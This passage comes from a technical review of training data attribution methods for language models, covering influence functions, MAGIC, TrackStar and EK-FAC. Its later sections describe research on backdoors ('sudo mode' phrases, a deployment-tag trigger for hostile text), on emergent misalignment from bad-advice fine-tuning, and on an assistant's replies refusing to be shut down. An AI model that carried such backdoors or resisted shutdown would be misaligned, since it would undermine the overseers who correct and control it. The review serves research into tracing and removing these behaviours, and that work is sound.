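The other condition is smoothness, which means that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training recipes fail it. The runs in which Schioppa and colleagues saw tiny changes grow exponentially would probably fail it too. Ilyas and Engstrom recommend modifying the recipe or, more simply, treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point. The second remedy leaves out the influence of all data seen before that point.

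### Open libraries and a common test

Academic researchers can use several of these methods through open libraries. Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC influence functions in PyTorch and can split the work across several GPUs. The dattri library covers more methods, but its benchmarks only include models up to the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the research group EleutherAI that includes the first open implementations of SOURCE and MAGIC. Its version of MAGIC offers an alternative schedule that saves more states than REPLAY's, a number proportional to the square root of the run's length, so that the extra computation grows only in proportion to that length.

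They also compared four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times to compute the LDS for 50 test passages.

| Method | What it works from | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole fine-tuning run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

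The order follows how much of the training run each method uses. The comparison is especially useful for EK-FAC because Grosse and colleagues never tested their estimates against retraining. An LDS of 0.26 means that EK-FAC predicts the effects of retraining only weakly. This result can't be assumed to hold for their 52-billion-parameter model, which is more than 400 times as large as GPT-2 and whose scores concerned pretraining.

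Quirke and colleagues also recorded the largest model for which each library could finish the calculation on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. With EK-FAC, both Bergson and Kronfluence reached 14 billion parameters. Without any curvature correction, Bergson reached 72 billion and Kronfluence 32 billion. These limits do not measure the accuracy of the results.

The study's largest test of MAGIC used a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered dangerous biological knowledge from its pretraining text. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous text, and scored each token's effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained it without the 10 per cent of tokens scored as most helpful. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent. This is encouraging, but it covers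 a single query and tests only whether the highest scores are useful.

They advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the available computation allows. When there are many queries, they recommend methods that can reuse stored gradients.

### Whether better curvature helps

Unlike MAGIC, methods that start from a finished model need to invert a curvature matrix. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate matrix improves predictions of retraining. The answer was not obvious, because real networks violate the assumptions of the influence formula even when the Hessian is exact.

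They used very small fully connected networks that classify 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, so that they could compute the Hessian itself. They then simplified it in four steps, first replacing it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, then dropping the curvature between layers, then approximating each layer with EK-FAC, and finally removing the eigenvalue correction to get K-FAC. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 subsets, each containing half of the data, and trained 50 models on each subset, or about 5,000 models per setting.

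More accurate Hessian approximations generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian did best, followed by the version without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC and K-FAC. Every method had a lower LDS in deeper networks. For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total drop in LDS. The negative entry is for a step that slightly raised the LDS.

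| Simplification | After 10 passes through the data | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the exact Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The abstract attributes most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues. They cause most of the error in the matrix in most settings, but K-FAC never accounts for more than 46 per cent of the drop in LDS. Late in training, the most damaging simplification was ignoring the curvature between layers, as EK-FAC does by design. Early in training, it was replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The PBRF uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian exactly, so when training has stopped early, the right matrix for the PBRF can be noticeably worse than the Hessian for predicting retraining.

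The study was small and included no convolutional networks or transformers, which limits these conclusions. Hong and colleagues also discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 instead of using damping. With damping as strong as Grosse and colleagues used, a more accurate matrix may matter less. Sindlinger and colleagues tested an estimate with no curvature correction alongside more accurate ones, and they cite work from 2026 suggesting that omitting the correction is not as poor a choice as it seems.

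Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. Instead of one trained model, they consider a Boltzmann distribution of parameters around it. A little extra weight on an example z shifts this distribution, and the average of an output f changes at the rate

d(average of f)/dε = −Cov(f, L(z, θ))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and ε is the extra weight on the example in the summed loss. We can estimate it by drawing many parameter settings with a noisy form of gradient descent and recording the output and the example's loss at each one.

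For the five numbers, the distribution of θ based on their summed losses is normal with mean 4 and variance 0.2. The covariance between θ and the loss on the measurement 10 is −1.2, so removing that measurement should change the average by −1.2. The influence formula gave the same answer by inverting the Hessian.

The estimate needs the loss of each training example at every sampled parameter setting, but no gradients for individual examples. The result depends, however, on how well the sampling explores settings near the trained model, which is hard to check in a network with billions of parameters. Quirke and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

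### Errors from the optimizer

Methods that follow the training run can go wrong if they assume a different update rule from the one used in training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined SGD-influence, a method derived for plain gradient descent and similar in form to Schioppa and colleagues' recursion. Developers usually train language models instead with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

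The difference between AdamW and plain gradient descent is clearest on the first step. Apart from weight decay, AdamW moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, however large its gradient. If leaving out an example halves a parameter's gradient, plain gradient descent would take half the step, but AdamW would take the same step. A formula for plain gradient descent would therefore assign the example an influence it did not have on that step.

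Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW's updates. They tested both formulas by leaving an example out of one batch, replaying the rest of the run unchanged and measuring the change in a validation loss. The table gives the rank correlations for some of their settings.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
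| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the correct optimizer improved the estimates in every setting, but some were still poor. The largest relative gain, on a convolutional network, was from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to useless. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how the parameters change. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, so the estimates were nearly perfect for examples used near the end of training.

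To choose training data, Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples during training by their predicted effect K steps later. On MNIST, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 but 25 at 0.0001. In all four settings they tried, scores with a short look-ahead worked at least as well as scores computed over a complete earlier run.

We cannot compare these correlations directly with the LDS, because they come from leaving one example out of a single step, while the LDS is based on removing a random share of the data. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which follows whatever optimizer the run uses.

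### Many queries

MAGIC's remaining problem is that each query needs its own backward pass, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of queries. TRAK and EK-FAC take about the same time for many queries as for one. For one query on CIFAR-10, though, Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC calculation took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower.

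Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share backward passes between queries. Starting a pass from the sum of two queries' gradients gives the sum of their scores, so a single pass can measure any weighted mixture of queries. Their method, SPELL, measures a limited number of mixtures and estimates each query's scores from them. It sets the weights so that queries with large scores do not dominate.

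They tested it on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple children's stories. They used 500 queries and removed a random 1 per cent of the data.

| Backward passes for 500 queries | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |

SPELL did better than other methods that used the same number of passes, but using a fifth as many passes roughly halved the LDS. Choosing better mixtures probably wouldn't recover much of the loss, because the queries depend on the training data in ways too different for a few mixtures to capture. Chen and colleagues also tried a near-ideal choice that can be made only with the complete scores, and with 50 passes it reached just 0.39 and 0.46.

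The number of queries matters even more for a large language model. At 3 to 5 training runs per query, a batch of 50 queries like those Grosse's team ran would take the computation of 150 to 250 training runs, each costing millions of dollars at that scale. All the LDS values for language models reported here come from fine-tuning, where runs are short and researchers control every step. Someone with a few questions about fine-tuning data can now predict retraining almost exactly, provided the random seed stays the same. For thousands of questions, or for questions about the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters, the practical methods are still EK-FAC and compressed gradients, which had LDS values of 0.26 and 0.18 on GPT-2.

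## Tests of whether the examples found are the relevant ones

Someone who asks where a language model learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland may want a sentence that states the fact, perhaps to cite it, or the training text that led the model to answer "Warsaw", perhaps to correct or remove it. These may be different texts. A model that has read "Warsaw" near "Poland" in thousands of news reports could answer correctly even if none of them called Warsaw the capital. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining, but not what kind of text the method ranks highest. Several groups have therefore compared the top-ranked examples with text they had reason to consider relevant.

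### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues compared methods for tracing facts. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model from Google, on template sentences stating facts it had not already learned. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 then retrieved the supporting sentences better than TracIn or a comparison of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning).

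Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, took the question from fine-tuning to pretraining. At Google DeepMind, they trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the largest model they could search all 365 million passages, whereas Grosse and colleagues had scanned samples of about 10 million. Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage's gradient into a short list of numbers in four steps:

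1. Divide each entry of the gradient by the square root of its average squared size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. This keeps a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the result.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, in the two-sided form that LoGra also uses.
3. Correct for curvature, using average products of the compressed gradients as a stand-in for the Gauss-Newton Hessian.
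4. Scale the list to length one.

Each query goes through the same steps, and a passage's score is the dot product of the two lists.

Queries about the same kind of fact share wording such as "is located in the following country", and passages that merely resembled this template ranked highly for many of them. Chang and colleagues addressed this in a new way, by mixing the queries' own gradients into the curvature estimate with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99. This shrinks gradients along about 1,000 directions that the queries have in common.

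The scaling step stops passages with large gradients from ranking highly for every query. Suppose a query's list is (1, 0) and two passages have the lists (30, 40) and (2, 0). Their dot products with the query's list are 30 and 2. After scaling, the scores are 0.6 and 1, so the second passage, which points the same way as the query, ranks first. But a scaled score measures a passage's effect on the query relative to how much the passage changes the model overall, so it no longer estimates the effect of adding the passage to the training data.

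For the main test, Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts, such as that Carleton College is in the USA, and a pool of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 2.5 of those sentences state a given fact. The researchers measured how well a method finds these sentences by its mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, averaged over the queries. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give 0.53. They measured influence with what they called a tail-patch test, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

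BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the facts, but TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the answers more. This difference narrowed with larger models and more training text, as more of the influential passages stated the fact. Many of the influential passages that didn't state it supported the answer by strengthening the model's priors about a type of relation, a common entity or a name. For instance, text about other American colleges would make the model more likely to answer "USA" when asked which country Carleton College is in.

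The tail-patch test favors gradient methods over BM25 because the effect of one small training step is roughly the dot product of that step with the query's gradient, which is close to what gradient methods compute. The test also measures only how one more training step on a passage would change a finished model, which may differ from how the model learned the fact. Chang and colleagues used it because they could not repeat the pretraining with each passage left out in turn.

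Their results also cast doubt on earlier tests, which had mixed the right sentences with only 300 others per query. In that setting, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences it fell to 0.001, the score a method would get if it ranked a correct sentence first for one query in a thousand and found none for the rest. The sentences it returned lowered the probability of the right answer. The researchers traced the failure mainly to the output function that TRAK differentiates and to its lack of scaling.

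### A challenge from fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the answer is mostly no. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with LoRA on data with known categories, and scored a method as accurate when its top-ranked training example came from the same category as the query.

They tested a plain dot product of gradients, LiSSA, and DataInf, an approximation designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA. For comparison, they used representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the training text and the test text instead of its gradients.

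One task was to trace a fine-tuned model's harmful replies to 20 harmful requests and answers, which were mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones in its training data. In others, the model had to name the emotion in a sentence, transform a sentence's grammar or solve arithmetic problems. The last task used backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that made the model comply with harmful requests, and the correct training example to find was one with the same phrase. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Llama 2.

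| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 categories | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, 10 categories | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
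| Backdoors, 1 phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, 5 phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The results for Mistral were similar. Representation similarity was at least 92 per cent accurate on every task, while the other methods ranged from 7.5 to 96 per cent.

In the third row, the dot product and LiSSA almost never found a harmful example, although picking one of the 250 examples at random would do so 8 per cent of the time. A few harmless examples must therefore have come first for nearly every query. For a reply about insider trading, for example, the top example was an explanation of linear regression. Large gradients can cause this, and the formula that Li and colleagues tested has no scaling step like TrackStar's to counter it. The results are therefore strong evidence against the unscaled formula on this kind of data, but weaker evidence against influence functions in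 general.

Li and colleagues attributed part of the failure to the curvature estimate. They argued that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has few directions with much curvature, so after damping nearly every direction gets the same multiplier, 1/λ. The corrected scores then resemble plain dot products, and LiSSA's results were almost identical to the dot product's. However, the few high-curvature directions can matter a great deal if the gradients lie mostly along them. In Grosse and colleagues' inflation example, the correction clearly improved the top of the list.

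Unfinished training was another possible cause of the gradient methods' poor results. Li and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that the accuracy of these methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while representation similarity did well throughout.

They considered their last explanation the most fundamental. Influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful. But the share of harmful requests it complied with changed by 0.24 percentage points after fine-tuning on harmless data and by 90.71 after fine-tuning on harmful data.

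This shows that distance is a poor guide to behaviour. An influence score instead takes the dot product of the parameter change with the query's gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its output depends only on a. Moving a by 0.13 changes the output, but moving b the same distance does not. The query's gradient is zero for b, so the score distinguishes the two moves.

Using categories as the standard also favours representation similarity, since texts of the same kind tend to produce similar activations. There is evidence that the category mattered for the harmful data. Llama 2 complied with 0.48 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. But these rates do not show which harmful example had the most effect, or whether a harmless one contributed.

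Li and colleagues came closer to a causal test by fine-tuning fresh models on only the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by representation similarity gave better models. On arithmetic, all the selections did about as well as the full dataset. The test is useful for selecting training data, but it measures what a new model can learn from the chosen examples, and the original model may have learned from others.

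### Whether the methods agree with one another

Li and colleagues' experiments did not settle how much the rankings overlap. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, directly compared 12 methods on five tasks, using seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use embeddings from a separate text model, and three use only shared words.

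Researchers measured whether the methods agree on which documents are similar to each other and on how to rank the whole training set. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method would rank higher.

Methods that used the same kind of information treated documents similarly, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little, and their agreement depended on the task but changed little from one model to another. Schoenegger and Roth concluded that the groups capture different notions of influence that only partly overlap.

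Earlier studies had nevertheless found that cheap similarity methods sometimes perform about as well as gradient methods in practice. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods may agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their complete rankings differ. The design of the pairwise test makes this distinction less sharp than it sounds. The test predicts from a single number, the difference between the first method's two scores, so it can do little more than copy that method's order or reverse it. If it copies the order, the share of pairs it gets right will be about

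(1 + τ)/2

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. A modest-looking correlation of 0.4 already means agreement on 70 per cent of pairs.

### Removing the evidence and training again

Agreement between methods cannot establish which one is right, because they may share an error. Sindlinger and colleagues, at the IT University of Copenhagen, built a test with a known right answer. They chose a property, such as the correct use of reflexive pronouns, and filtered out the sentences that showed it. They then trained two models from the same starting parameters, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data.

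Their queries were pairs of sentences that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had presumably taught the full model the difference. A good method should rank the removed sentences highly for these pairs.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 or 356 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers scored 5 million sentences for each property. To isolate the property, they subtracted a sentence's influence on the incorrect member of a pair from its influence on the correct one. They compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all on compressed gradients scaled to length one. Precision is the percentage of the ten highest-scoring sentences that showed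 the property. These are the results for the 5.6-billion-token training set.

| Property and example pair | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers: "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
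| Question order: "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four properties, and EK-FAC gave almost the same rankings (a correlation of at least 0.97). In a small test with 16 query pairs per property, the researchers also tried Grosse and colleagues' method of compressing the query gradients into 32 pairs of lists. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from random projections, though precision was never more than 6 percentage points below the best. Both methods are approximations, so the test does not show which gave the better ranking.

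Finding the sentences behind a fact was harder. Sindlinger and colleagues used multiple-choice facts, such as the capital of a country, and kept those whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. Precision was at most 35 per cent for the model trained on general text and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. These figures are far above what a random draw from millions of sentences would give, and are in line with Ruis and colleagues' searches, in which the top 500 documents included one that supported the fact only 30 to 55 per cent of the time.

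The low precision on facts may be partly due to the test itself. On general text, the full model got 52 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 30 right that the full model got wrong. On Wikipedia the numbers were 261 and 158. If the models differed only by chance, we would expect the two numbers in each pair to be about equal. So many of the 52 differences may be due to random variation in training rather than to the removed sentences. By contrast, the split was 69 to 1 for the quantifier pattern, where precision was highest.

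The risk of such accidents is greater because the two models read their data in different orders, and the researchers trained with only one random seed. They also found a kind of interference in which deleting the sentences about Warsaw can stop a model from choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so the model chooses Prague instead.

### The BM25 comparison

BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, against 30.3 per cent for K-FAC. It matched the best influence method on question order and did worse in every other case.

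BM25 gets a perfect score because of how the test works. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for "himself". The filter for this property also matches reflexive pronouns, so any sentence containing "himself" counts as a correct result, whatever its grammar. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the same subtraction amounts to searching for "France", which returns many sentences that never mention Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did substantially better on facts.

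Ranking by the correct sentence alone is also closer to normal use, since a developer investigating a model's answer seldom has a matching wrong answer to subtract. Without the subtraction, the influence methods did about as well on quantifiers, question order and facts, but considerably worse on reflexives and words that need a negation. For those last two, the precision in the table overstates what ranking by the correct sentence alone would achieve.

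### Sentences that help without showing the property

Many of the influential sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, for example, but it could help a model learn that a word referring back to "the boy" should be masculine. For words that need a negation, some influential sentences contained only the negation or only the word that needs it.

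Most of the sentences that did show the property contained the exact word in the query. At 5.6 billion tokens, the share was 96 per cent for reflexives, 89 per cent for quantifiers and 79 per cent for words that need a negation. The searches were therefore better at finding other uses of the same word than at finding other instances of the same rule.

For facts, 66 per cent of the top sentences from K-FAC on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences with both entities as correct. However, their filter had also removed sentences that mentioned just one, unless that entity was very common, so some of the sentences counted as misses were part of the evidence they had removed. Across all the top sentences, 22 per cent were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of them mentioned one of the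 correct entities. The researchers attributed the fragments to the scaling step, which corrects for passages with large gradients but also gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

Imperfect filters also affected precision. The researchers checked two of them by hand on 100 sentences each. The quantifier filter caught 78 per cent of the real cases, and the question-order filter caught 62 per cent. Some sentences with the property therefore stayed in the filtered data, where the test counted them as irrelevant.

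Whether related sentences deserve their high scores depends on their causal effect on the model. Retraining experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that many do deserve them, since removing the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly show a grammatical pattern hurt accuracy on that pattern more than removing random sentences did. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," has a reflexive that agrees with its subject but lacks the relative clause that the full pattern requires.

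Indirect evidence like this made up most of the highest-scoring text. Sentences that directly showed a pattern accounted for a median of 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and at most 34.1 per cent. By Sindlinger and colleagues' test, nearly all the rest would count as mistakes, but the retrained models did worse without those sentences.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether these sentences were simply good general training text. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but removing the evidence for another pattern lowered it by only 0.3. The influential sentences overlapped by an average of 11.7 per cent for patterns in the same grammatical category and 5.8 per cent for patterns in different categories. The method was not given information about which patterns were related, so the greater overlap within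 categories is good evidence that the scores reflect grammatical structure.

For the five patterns with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But Dai and colleagues drew the direct examples at random and picked the indirect sentences for their high influence, so the comparison does not show that direct examples matter less.

The retraining test supports the ranking only for large groups. Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences at a time, so a drop in accuracy cannot confirm that any particular sentence near the top belongs there. The test queries also differed from the sentence pairs used to compute the scores but came from the same templates. Training the 270 models for this check took most of the study's roughly 5,700 GPU-hours, even with such small networks, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it at a larger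 scale.

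## Use in finding and changing the data behind unwanted behaviour

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to ask whether an assistant's alarming replies, such as refusing to be shut down, came from copying particular texts or from something more general. Developers trying to remove such behaviour also need to know this, because deleting a few passages might stop copying but would probably not remove a general tendency.

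Removing the cause is harder, partly because much of an assistant's behaviour comes from training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a fixed set of example replies, so we can still ask how the model would change if one of them had a different weight. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training rewards some of them. Removing one reply changes the model, which changes the replies it writes next. The influence formula assumes a fixed dataset, so it leaves out this effect.

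A behaviour can also come from both pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character that the model learned from fiction and news during pretraining. A search of the fine-tuning data would then find the examples that strengthened the character, but not the text the model learned it from.

### Which bad advice makes a model misbehave

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on incorrect medical advice has a similar effect, while fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same data does not.

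In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some bad examples contribute more than others. The project appears to have grown out of Jaburi and colleagues' *Mitigating emergent misalignment with data attribution* (2025), which *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists as a withdrawn conference submission.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, sampled ten replies to each, and had another language model score every reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Replies that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 per cent of replies were aligned. Afterwards, about 45 per cent were misaligned.

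Paulo and colleagues combined the gradients of all these replies into one query, weighting each by the difference between the reply's score and the average for that question. If a question has only two replies, scoring 1 and 9, their gradients have weights of −4 and +4, so anything the replies have in common, such as being in English, cancels out. The researchers then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times, using four random starts and three data orders.

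For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. It labelled all the training examples unsafe, so they ordered them by the probabilities behind its labels.

| Fifth of the career advice removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
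| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores therefore separated the more damaging examples from the less damaging ones better than the classifier did. Two other datasets, of bad automotive and educational advice, showed the same pattern. Cosine similarity between gradients, which leaves out the curvature, did almost as well as EK-FAC. The length of an example and the model's loss on it were poor predictors of how damaging it was.

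The deletion did little to remove the behaviour, however. The 4,720 remaining examples still contained bad advice, and a random 5 per cent of the original data, or 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. Some of the difference between examples reflects how well they teach the narrow task of giving bad career advice. Training on only the least influential fifth reduced bad answers to career questions from about 95 per cent to slightly below 80.

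A developer is more likely to face a mixture of good and bad data. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC. WildGuard was also better at telling the two apart, ranking a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for EK-FAC. So when the harm is visible in the text, a ready-made classifier may be enough.

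The rankings were fairly stable for a single model. Scores from two runs with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, whereas K and Søgaard had found almost no agreement between small networks trained from different starting points. It probably helped that every fine-tuning run began from the same pretrained model and that the query averaged over hundreds of replies.

Scores from different models agreed much less. On the automotive advice dataset, most rank correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets some were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own scores. A developer would therefore do better to use scores from the model they want to change.

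Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made the influential examples so damaging. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence.

### Scoring examples against a trait

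A query based on a single reply can pick up the wrong features of that reply. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the training examples by the features that another language model represented in them. The groups with the most influence on the reply concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, none of which explains the violent advice.

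They replaced the reply's loss with an internal measure of the trait. Let a(x) be the model's activations at one layer when it processes a text x, and let v be a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The query becomes f = vᵀa(x), and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

For the revenge question, this moved groups about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression to the top. Almost all their influence came from the harmful half of the training data.

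Computing this score takes as long as computing an ordinary influence score, so Kowal and colleagues also derived cheaper versions. By the chain rule, both gradients in the formula pass through the layer's activations. If we replace the inverse Hessian and the matrices linking parameters to activations with the identity, we are left with the dot product of v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. That gradient roughly reflects how the activations on the training reply differ from those on the reply the model would have written itself. This leads to a score called the projection difference:

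vᵀ[a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)]

The vector filter drops the second term and uses only vᵀa(training reply). Suppose one training reply measures 5 along v, and the model's own reply to the same prompt measures 4.8. A second training reply measures 3, and the model's own reply to that prompt measures 0. The vector filter ranks the first training reply higher (5 against 3), although it would teach the model almost nothing new. The projection difference ranks the second higher (3 against 0.2).

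Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and about 1,170 with either gradient method, not counting the time to fit the curvature. Replacing matrices with the identity is a drastic simplification, so the evidence for the faster scores has to come from retraining.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using datasets of medical advice, political opinions, code and school mathematics. Half of the replies in each dataset were harmful or mistaken. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and had a language model judge how "evil" or sycophantic the new replies were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions in every setting. The scores that need less compute also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical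 advice. On the mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like evil replies, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The comparison did not include a text classifier such as WildGuard, which might have done well on the medical advice, though perhaps not on the mathematics.

The methods that used v correlated more strongly with one another than the gradient-free methods did with ordinary influence functions, so the choice of query seems to matter at least as much as the curvature correction.

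The vector filter, the simplest method, did best on realistic data. OpenAssistant is a public collection of conversations that people wrote to train assistants, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Kowal and colleagues ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained on only the safest ones. When trained on the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest, the model still reached 67 on the conversation test and had an evil score of 0.8. The gradient methods, which take 20 times as long, did not match this.

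In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues traced a hidden behaviour to its training data with a method that does not require knowing what to look for. They trained a model of 33 million parameters to write hostile text whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag, then compared its internal features before and after this training and used the new ones as queries. The best set of features ranked the training examples that taught the behaviour far above the harmless ones, with an average precision of about 0.95. This is encouraging for finding backdoors, though an analyst would need the model from before the suspect training and some clean data.

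### Deleting examples and rewriting them

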